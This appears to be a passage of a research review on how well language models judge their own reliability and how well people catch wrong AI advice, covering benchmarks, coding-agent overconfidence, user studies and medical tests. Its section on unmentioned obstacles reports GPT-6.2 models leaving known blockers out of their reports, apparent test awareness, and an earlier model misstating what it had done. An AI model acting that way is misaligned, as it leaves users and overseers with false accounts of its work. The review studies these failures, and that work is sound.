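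The figure of 20 doesn't measure discrimination, which a user also needs to know, and the leaderboard has no column for it. Scale Labs calls calibration an important metric, but the leaderboard lists no calibration error for Sonnet 5.5, a new entry in fourth place.

The organisers also picked questions because models get them wrong, which makes those models look more overconfident than they are on ordinary questions. They sent a question to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it or, if it was multiple choice, had done no better than chance. Of more than 70,000 submissions, 13,000 passed this filter.

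### Too sure on hard questions, too unsure on easy ones

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of difficulty in eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer: o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six were chat models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

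Across all the questions, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest Llama model were underconfident. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

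A model can be underconfident on easy tests and overconfident on hard ones simply because its confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. If it reports 80% confidence on every question, it will be 15 points underconfident on a test where it gets 95% right and 20 points overconfident on one where it gets 60% right. The waterworks adviser had the same fault, and its users would have found it slightly underconfident about wells and far too confident about the river.

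A logic test and a trivia test differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval, in which only the difficulty varies. They tell the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the real probability. For the 1-year margin, the models averaged 34.2% confidence when the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they averaged 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

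These averages hide a large difference between chat models and reasoning models. Michael and colleagues measured how steeply overconfidence rose with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence adjusts fully to difficulty and 1 means that it does not adjust at all. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence barely changed with difficulty. The chat models averaged 0.73 and the reasoning models 0.17. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

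This is good evidence that some models can lower their confidence when a question is hard. But the difficulty is easy to see in LifeEval because the question states the margin, and the life tables may have been in the models' training data. Nothing in the manager's question about phosphate showed that it was harder than the dozens before it. Michael and colleagues also left out 54 replies in which a model hedged with a phrase such as "maybe", because their scoring method could not handle them.

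### Declining to answer

When a model declines a question, even a careless user is unlikely to miss the warning. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests whether models do this, using factual questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining does not change it. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, which also include those it declined or answered in part.

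Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrongly. It failed to answer 32% correctly, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions to which it gave a wrong answer, is 22/32, or about 69%.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its accuracy must be much lower than Fable's, because its net score is not among the top three and so cannot be above 46. If *a* is its accuracy in per cent, then

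*a* − 0.04 × (100 − *a*) ≤ 46,

which means that *a* is at most about 48. Argon gets at least 20 fewer questions in every hundred right. The same method gives the accuracy of Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
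| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 48% | about 2% | at least 50% | 4% | at least 4% |

(Rounding makes the second row add up to 101%.)

Which model makes the better adviser depends on how harmful an error is. If errors carry no penalty, Fable scores 9 points higher than Carbon and at least 20 higher than Argon. If a wrong answer loses three times what a right answer gains, so that answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence, Fable's score per hundred questions drops to 2, while Carbon would score 45 and Argon at most 42. A town with an engineer on call should prefer one of the Gemini models, since the engineer can answer the questions it declines. Someone with no other source of advice might reasonably choose Fable and accept the errors.

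Argon's refusals are clearly selective. No model on the test gets more than 68% right, so if Argon had declined questions at random, roughly a third or more of its remaining answers would probably have been wrong. The actual share is far smaller. The refusals may still reflect how cautious the developer made the model as much as what the model can detect about itself. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, a short note about how answers would be marked made GPT-5-mini answer almost everything. To find out how many of the declined questions Argon would have got right, one would have to make it answer them.

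The hallucination rate can also mislead by itself. Two models that each answer 10% of questions wrongly have rates of 20% and 50% if the first gets half the questions right and the second gets 80% right. The second has the higher rate even though it gives no more false answers and many more correct ones. Companies' published rates can also change. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed its published hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, and the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes to give its best estimate of the available models' performance. The newer model was well ahead in both versions, but figures that can change this much are a poor basis for fine comparisons.

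AA-Omniscience tests recall of facts, which a model either knows or doesn't. Much expert advice also requires skill, such as diagnosing a fault or fixing a program, and the adviser may have to decide whether to attempt a task before it has an answer to assess.

### Predicting success before a task

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on how confident models are, before attempting a task, that they will succeed. The experiments used programming tasks because running the code shows whether it works. They tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

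The first experiment used 1,140 short Python programming tasks. The researchers asked each model for the probability that it would succeed at each task, and separately had it attempt the task. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their estimates carried some information about which tasks they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to have higher AUROCs, though most Claude models still had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning because a reasoning model could have solved the task before estimating its chance of success. Reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval, so models may estimate their success more accurately in normal use than these results suggest.

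The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model went through 512 sequences of nine work contracts, offered one at a time. Each contract was for a programming task that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the model could decline it. The researchers picked the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one, and let it see its earlier decisions and results. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, and one with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

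GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and ended with a profit of about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer contracts as failures accumulated, reached the ideal acceptance rate of 50% by the fifth contract, and made a growing profit. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved. But their AUROC rose only slightly, and Sonnet 3.5's did not rise at all.

A model can profit this way only if it can already tell, to some extent, which contracts it can fulfil. Declining half the contracts at random would still earn nothing, because the model would decline equal numbers of successes and failures. But suppose it accepts 70% of the contracts it can fulfil and 30% of those it can't. It then accepts half of all contracts and earns 0.35 − 0.15 = 20 cents on each one offered. Sonnet 3.5 could probably tell the contracts apart to some extent from the start, but it gained nothing from this ability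 while it accepted nearly all of them.

Every model remained at least somewhat overconfident, still predicting success more than half the time after failing half of the tasks it had seen. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given these inflated estimates, which suggests that the estimates were the main problem. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found a problem with the decisions instead, since its models kept answering when errors carried heavy penalties. Both findings may hold, because Barkan and colleagues' contracts did not require models to adjust their caution to higher stakes. Failure cost as much as success paid, so a model only had to decide whether it was more likely to succeed than fail.

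### Confidence while the work goes on

In the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to make 499 longer repairs to real software. The models worked as agents, carrying out many steps and using tools such as a file editor. After each use of a tool, the model estimated its chance of eventual success.

The researchers expected the models' estimates to improve as they became familiar with the task, but most models' estimates did not. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their discrimination improved at first, because their confidence rose quickly on repairs that would succeed, but later fell below its starting level because their confidence also rose gradually on repairs that would fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models had significantly better discrimination after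 finishing than at the first step. Several models used reasoning in this experiment, but they predicted their success no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied the same question with newer models and harder repairs, using 100 tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. One copy of a model attempted each repair, and a separate copy estimated the chance that the repair would work, either before it began, partway through, or after seeing the finished code.

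| Model | Repairs that worked | Average estimate after the repair | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Gemini 3 Pro was even more confident before the work began, with an average estimate of 99%. Estimates that high are almost no help in telling an easy repair from a hopeless one. Overall, when a repair was going to fail or had failed, the models gave it at least a 70% chance of success in 62% of cases. They made the opposite mistake much less often, giving a successful repair less than a 30% chance in 11% of cases.

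All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the repair than after it, although they had less information. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code distracts the model from how hard the task was. One model had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before starting, it estimated a 45% chance of success and noted that it might not know the exact name of a setting. After seeing tidy code, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the repair failed. The waterworks manager was in a similar position when the adviser showed a neat calculation that left out the chloride.

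The estimates fell as a repair went on. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58% after a quarter of the steps and 17% after three-quarters, and the 17% was below its true success rate. But confidence fell by about as much on repairs that would succeed as on those that would fail, so the drop was little help in deciding when to stop. This seems to conflict with the rising confidence that Barkan and colleagues saw in Claude Sonnet models, though in both studies a change in confidence was a poor guide to the outcome. The two teams used different models and tasks. They also questioned the models differently: Barkan and colleagues asked the model that was doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked another copy that read the record of it.

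Asking several models would not have helped much either. Before the repairs, all three agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Goldman's novice should gain nothing from a second source that tends to agree whether the claim is true or false, and these models mostly made the same overoptimistic predictions. When Kaddour and colleagues told the models to look for bugs in the finished code before giving an estimate, agreement fell to 44%, and 38% of the shared predictions were right. The instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence almost equally on good and bad repairs, so a fixed correction to its estimates would have worked as well. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more on bad repairs than on good ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

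These experiments did not compare the models with people. Barkan and colleagues cite work on trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which language models distinguished their successes from their failures about as well as people or better. A human programmer might also be too optimistic about a difficult repair, so the case for a human fallback should not rest on the assumption that people judge their own abilities better.

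### Obstacles that go unmentioned

An agent may also meet a definite obstacle and leave it out of its report, so the user gets no warning even though the system had the necessary information. OpenAI found more such omissions in two models it released in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's model for the hardest projects and Sol as its model for everyday work. OpenAI's report on their safety tests, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers these omissions in a chapter called "Blocker Deception".

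The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary of results from alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Both models performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. This makes the results harder to apply to ordinary work, because the model might report more or fewer obstacles when it doesn't recognise a test.

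OpenAI had already met a related problem in September, when it dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. One reason was that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which is based on reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

These omissions differ from the overconfidence in the programming experiments, where the models may have had no usable sign that they would fail. A model that has just looked for a file and not found it has a clear sign. OpenAI described the omitted obstacles as known, so the models had apparently detected them. The effect on the user is much the same, because a manager who receives a finished-looking report on the phosphate dose cannot tell that the adviser failed to open the river's laboratory sheet.

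### Does self-knowledge improve with capability?

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani et al., 2026) reviews research on how well language models monitor their own performance. Most studies that compare models of different sizes find that larger ones do this better. But Liu and colleagues warn that the evidence is thin, because it comes mainly from very small models and large commercial models of undisclosed size, with little from mid-sized models. The tasks also differ so much between studies that the results are hard to combine.

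Their review also gives reasons to doubt that better reasoning automatically improves self-assessment. In one study, which used only digit-manipulation exercises, long chains of reasoning raised accuracy but made it harder for models to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In some model families, the smallest reasoning model was best at telling them apart. Reasoning models did far better than the others on LifeEval but had no advantage on long software repairs. Reasoning may help most when a model can work out the difficulty from the question itself, as it can when the margin is 1 year or 20 years.

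Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers ask models for their confidence. Liu and colleagues describe experiments in which more than three-quarters of the confidence scores on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on just three values. A scale from 0 to 20 made the scores more informative. Results also depend on the measure. A model's AUROC depends partly on how good it is at the task, so some researchers use a ratio that compares the information in its confidence with the information it needed to answer as well as it did. In one comparison, this ratio reversed the AUROC ranking of the models. The ratio also varied between subjects for the same model, so a model that judges its answers well in history may not do so in chemistry.

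The most direct evidence against a simple link between a model's ability and how well it knows its limits comes from comparing models on the same test. Two entries with 46% accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam have calibration errors of 20 and 51. The most accurate model on AA-Omniscience gives wrong answers to most of the questions it doesn't know the answer to, while less accurate models usually decline to answer. In the contract experiment, Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Claude Sonnet models, although more capable models tended to learn better from their failures.

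More capable models make fewer errors, which in itself protects users. Some have also become better at stating their confidence or at declining to answer, so language models can become less overconfident. But these gains are so uneven that nobody can infer a model's self-knowledge from its accuracy, and a waterworks that chose its adviser by accuracy alone could still get an overconfident one. The gains are least certain for confidence stated before attempting a task, where the newest models in the two programming studies were GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Barkan and colleagues expected that calibration could improve rapidly, and their results are not measurements of GPT-6.2 Astra or other models of late 2026.

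## Can users tell when the advice is wrong?

When an adviser's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, it is left to the user to catch its mistakes. Several research teams have put members of the public in a position like the waterworks manager's and measured how well these people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Judging an answer by its text

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be right. They recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each 40 questions from MMLU, ranging from high-school to professional level, according to their university, UC Irvine (2025). In the first experiment, participants read the model's ordinary answers and explanations. They consistently overestimated the chance that an answer was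 right, and the explanations did not help them judge it.

Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence. That confidence matched the models' accuracy better than the readers' estimates did, a difference the team calls the calibration gap. It also better separated right answers from wrong ones, a difference they call the discrimination gap. The internal confidence therefore contained some information about the models' reliability that their prose did not convey.

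The second experiment put some of this information into words. Answers came with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and with explanations of different lengths. Readers' confidence followed the phrases closely. It also rose with the length of the explanation, even when the longer explanations were no more accurate.

From the answers participants had already rated, the team then selected only those whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. Both gaps were narrower for these answers in all three models studied, although readers were generally still less well calibrated than the models. This result shows what matched wording could achieve, but the team did not test a redesigned assistant.

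### Advice that is nearly always wrong

People who are bad at judging answers could still protect themselves by admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people do this when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were given six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose these questions because the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

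In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers recorded in advance. This time the share of questions people declined fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it. Across all the conditions without payment, access to AI cut correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. People answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right alone. Only one of the experiments measured confidence, and in that one the average rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

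Three of the experiments also tested the effect of payment. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In the experiment summarised below, every question came with a reminder of this rule. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong | Right share of answers given |
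|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% | 41% |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% | 11% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% | 46% |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% | 17% |

Under this rule, an answer is worth giving only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Paid participants without AI would have nearly broken even, losing about 3 cents each over the six questions, while those with AI would have lost about 36 cents. Payment made people more careful with the advice. They asked for it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined to answer more often and got more right. But they still declined far less than people without AI, and the same was true in another experiment, where the advice appeared automatically.

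These figures do not measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions the model would get wrong. Leading models of July 2026 were often right on five of the six questions. Participants also had little reason to expect such bad advice, and answering more questions with an assistant's help is sensible if the assistant is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct.

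### Advice that is right half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could choose to consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation in both cases.

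In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when its advice was right and 31.5% when its advice was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

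Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. Wharton (2026), the business school where both work, presents it as part of a theory in which AI is a third mode of thinking alongside intuition and deliberation. The data can be explained without that theory. The experiments count anyone who follows wrong advice as surrendering, though that person may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing rather than accepted the advice without thought. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a better-informed system can be rational.

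Their results show a benefit too. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people without it. Let *q* be the share of puzzles on which the advice is right. People do equally well with and without the chatbot when

71.0*q* + 31.5(1 − *q*) = 45.8,

which gives *q* ≈ 0.36. If people used it in the same way, a chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would help them on average. An adviser could easily exceed that on familiar questions and fall below it on a kind of question it handles badly.

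The break-even point depends on how well people do by themselves. In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. On the one puzzle that everyone had to solve without the chatbot, 64% of them were right, compared with 42% of the control group. By the same calculation, a chatbot would have to be right about 53% of the time to help this group, but only 31% of the time to help the control group. Although this group rejected wrong advice more often, it still lowered their accuracy by 19 points, because they would have solved more of the puzzles on their own.

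The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. People who hardly used the chatbot solved 34% of the puzzles with the time limit and 52% without it. Frequent users with the limit solved 71% when the advice was right but 12% when it was wrong. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, people in a hurry seem to gain a lot from a good adviser but have little protection from a bad one.

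### Learning from a track record

Shaw and Nave's third experiment combined payment with feedback, so it cannot separate their effects. Jones, Wong and colleagues varied feedback alone in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether it persuaded them.

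Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference to how often it persuaded participants. On questions about which they were unsure, an assistant that had been right four times out of four persuaded 90% of them, and one that had been wrong all four times persuaded 89%. In a harder test, the assistant argued against correct answers that participants had given with about 95% confidence. Without feedback, it persuaded 38% of participants after a perfect record and 48% after a poor one, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 67% and 21%.

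These results support Goldman's condition that a track record helps novices only if they can see the outcomes. Trust started high in these experiments, so feedback mainly taught people to rely less on a bad assistant. When nobody can check an assistant's track record, people keep their initial trust in it.

Participants could detect some errors. In one experiment without feedback, they rated the always-right assistant as wrong less often than the others, although they were no more likely to follow it. In the first two experiments, when the assistant disputed an answer they were very sure of on the first question, it persuaded 84% of them if its claim was true and 57% if it was false. This gap disappeared on questions where people were unsure, and it did not appear on the first question of the third experiment. People may therefore detect some errors in areas they know, but they mostly seek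 advice about unfamiliar subjects.

The researchers also designed the assistant to be unusually persuasive, instructing it to argue for its assigned answer as effectively as possible and allowing it to make false statements. An adviser that is merely mistaken might argue less hard or concede when a user objects. On the other hand, participants had read a warning that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically.

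### Why wrong advice persuades

One likely cause is that people take confidence as a sign of skill. This is often reasonable with a human colleague, who may hesitate when a problem is beyond their ability. In the Steyvers experiments, a few words expressing confidence or doubt changed readers' estimates of how likely the model's answers were to be right. Those estimates were more accurate when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, but the same habit misleads people when a model always sounds sure.

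Fluency and length seem to have a separate effect. Jones and colleagues found that full conversations with an assistant persuaded 42% of participants to abandon a right answer, compared with 17% for a bare statement of the assistant's answer. In another experiment, an AI assistant persuaded people 83% of the time, while humans in the same role did so 65% of the time. The AI's messages were about four times as long, but the AI also had more knowledge of the subjects, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length. The result is still consistent with readers' higher confidence in long explanations.

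People may also mistake the adviser's knowledge for their own. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. The team's own confidence figures are weaker evidence of this because they measure how sure people were of their answers, and someone who trusts an assistant can be more confident in an answer without feeling more knowledgeable.

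Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, measured people's confidence in the AI separately from their confidence in themselves. Participants planned four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. In the first study, 200 people could request a plan written by GPT-4. Those who did tended to have less confidence in their own planning and more in the AI. In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Those who received it gained confidence in the AI and in themselves, and because assignment was random, the advice probably caused both increases.

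Colombatto and colleagues also deleted a key step from each of the AI's plans. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss the deleted step, even though the instructions suggested checking important information and the best plan for each event won $10.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is how often people's final answers agree with the advice, but this can overstate the advice's influence. In the Shaw and Nave puzzles, the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people are tempted to give anyway. Some participants who "followed" it would have given the same answer without help, so the 80% figure overstates how many it misled. The 14-point drop in accuracy relative to people without a chatbot is a better estimate of the harm.

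Ibrahim and colleagues describe two measures that allow for such prior agreement. Both require people to answer before they see the advice. The switch fraction is the share of people who abandon their first answer for the adviser's. For numerical answers, the weight of advice measures how far they move:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If the manager first guesses a dose of 1 milligram per litre, the adviser recommends 3, and the manager settles on 2.5, the weight is 1.5/2 = 0.75. Neither measure shows whether the person should have changed their estimate. Judging that requires measuring separately how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

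The average of those two rates roughly measures how well users can tell right advice from wrong. Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything scores 50%. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot accepted 92.7% of right advice and rejected 20.2% of wrong advice, for a score of 56%. In the third, the score was 54% in the control group and 67% with payment and feedback. For a yes-or-no decision like this, the score equals the AUROC, so without payment and feedback these users were close to chance.

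Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, use a broader index that adds up the probabilities of four outcomes:

- the final answer is right although the advice was wrong;
- the person changes a wrong answer after right advice;
- the person and the advice are both right, and the person becomes more confident;
- the person and the advice are both wrong, and the person becomes less confident.

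The index gives credit for well-placed doubt, which a count of right answers would miss. But a person who was already fully confident in a right answer gets no credit when the adviser agrees, because their confidence cannot rise. The index is more useful for comparing displays than as an absolute grade.

### Showing the adviser's confidence

Fregosi and colleagues used this index to test whether confidence labels help. They asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI system that was right on half of them. Each piece of advice was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles, right advice was labelled high or wrong advice was labelled low. On seven, right advice was labelled low or wrong advice was labelled high. The other five were labelled medium.

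The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the confidence labels matched it, but by only 2 when they were reversed. The index of appropriate reliance was also lower with reversed labels, at 0.25 instead of 0.47. The matching and reversed labels were on different puzzles, which everyone solved in the same order, so differences between puzzles may account for some of the gap. On a four-point scale of usefulness, participants rated high-confidence advice 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. They rated advice with matching labels only slightly more useful than advice with reversed ones (2.21 against 2.09). A company that judged its product by user satisfaction would therefore have a reason to make it sound confident.

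Fregosi and colleagues describe the matching labels as well calibrated, but what they varied was mainly discrimination. A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose people follow a share *a* of the advice labelled high and a share *b* of the advice labelled low, and have nothing else to go on. Let the adviser attach the high label to a share *r* of its right answers and a share *w* of its wrong ones. Then

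share of right advice followed − share of wrong advice followed = (*a* − *b*) × (*r* − *w*).

The first factor is how strongly people respond to the label, and the second is how well the label distinguishes right advice from wrong. If either is zero, showing the label cannot help people choose which advice to follow.

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and people follow 90% of high-confidence answers and 30% of low-confidence ones. If 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong answers are labeled high-confidence, people follow 78% of each, or about 55 right answers and 23 wrong ones. If only 20% of the wrong answers are labeled high-confidence, people still follow about 55 right answers but only about 13 wrong ones.

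An uncertainty display based on a weak signal can even make matters worse. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole reply, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on uncertain words.

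None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading made people agree with the AI more. The other two displays made people less confident in their own answers, and the diagram also made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided, as though the scores made checking unnecessary. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select replies based on how good their uncertainty scores were, and they warn that such scores often show high confidence in wrong answers. The study therefore fairly tests what users might have seen from that model, but not what a more informative score could do.

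### Hedged wording

An AI adviser can also express uncertainty with phrases such as "I'm not sure" instead of numbers or coloured text. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people often find words more natural, but that numbers are less ambiguous. *U-Lens* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which hedges changed users' trust, their reliance on the answer and their performance on the task.

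Small differences in phrasing can affect how much users rely on wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced this reliance, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective. People also attach different probabilities to the same word. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that over half a century of research has repeatedly found this variation, although five expressions, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", are consistent enough to serve as a standard scale in medicine and intelligence work. Using numbers doesn't entirely solve the problem. Fregosi and colleagues chose verbal labels partly because some earlier studies had treated 75% confidence as high and others as medium.

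If a model says "I'm not sure" with every answer, users may ignore the phrase, or they may trust all the answers less, including the good ones.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Another proposal is to make people commit to an answer before seeing the adviser's, so that they think about the question and notice a disagreement. Participants did this in the experiments by Jones and by Fregosi, but neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice straight away, so they cannot show how much the step helps. They do show that it is not enough, because many people in the Jones experiments gave up a right answer that they had stated with near certainty minutes earlier.

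Answering before seeing the advice probably protects people who know something about the subject. The more confident participants were at the start, the less often the assistant changed their minds. But a manager who has never heard that chloride attacks solder has no firm view to begin with. Recording the manager's first answer would at least show afterwards how often the advice changed a decision.

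### Turning down good advice

Making people more sceptical can also lead them to reject advice that would have helped them. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review of older research which found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards someone else's advice, even when averaging the two views equally would be more accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues describe algorithm aversion, in which people ignore accurate recommendations from a machine or avoid using it, for example after seeing it make mistakes.

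Confidence labels can produce this kind of underuse. When people in the Fregosi study answered wrongly and then received the right answer with a low-confidence label, they were more likely to keep their wrong answer than to switch. With a high-confidence label, they were more likely to switch. Giving a correct answer too low a confidence label can therefore do harm, particularly if the user's own judgment is the only fallback. Fregosi's participants were in that position, and people in an earlier pilot had solved only about 26% of such puzzles alone.

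People can also miss good advice by not asking for it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, of the puzzles the chatbot would have answered correctly, participants got 29% wrong and did not consult it on 46%. If, without asking, they did about as well as people who had no chatbot, then not asking accounts for roughly 25 of the 29 percentage points, and rejecting right advice for only about 4. Not asking was reasonable with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. With a much better one it would be the more serious mistake, and these participants had no way of knowing which kind they had.

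## What has been found in medicine?

The film and puzzle experiments tested members of the public. Studies in medicine have also tested doctors, who should be much better at catching a wrong answer, and have compared AI models with the doctors who would otherwise decide. Most of these studies use vignettes, short written descriptions of a patient. A vignette gives every participant the same case, but it leaves out what a doctor would see or hear in the room, and participants can't question the patient.

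### Questions with no right answer

An ordinary medical exam always lists the right answer among the options, so a model that doesn't know it can still pick the most plausible one. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on MetaMedQA, in which some questions lack the right option and others cannot be answered at all. Missing-answer recall is the share of the first kind on which a model reports that no option is right, and unknown recall is the share of the second kind that it recognises as unanswerable. All twelve models had serious weaknesses. They did well on normal questions but answered confidently even when every option was wrong.

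Those models are now old. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) tested a small OpenAI model and the much stronger GPT-5.5 on 1,373 MetaMedQA questions.

| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| Missing-answer recall | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unknown recall | 25.9% | 56.2% |

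Overconfidence fell from 23 points to 6, and GPT-5.5's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. But a model that was right 84.9% of the time and stated 84.9% confidence in every answer would have a Brier score of 0.128, only slightly worse than GPT-5.5's. The smaller model would have scored better if it had stated 56% confidence every time. GPT-5.5 also failed to notice about a third of the missing answers and 44% of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was still high. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from newer training and how much from size.

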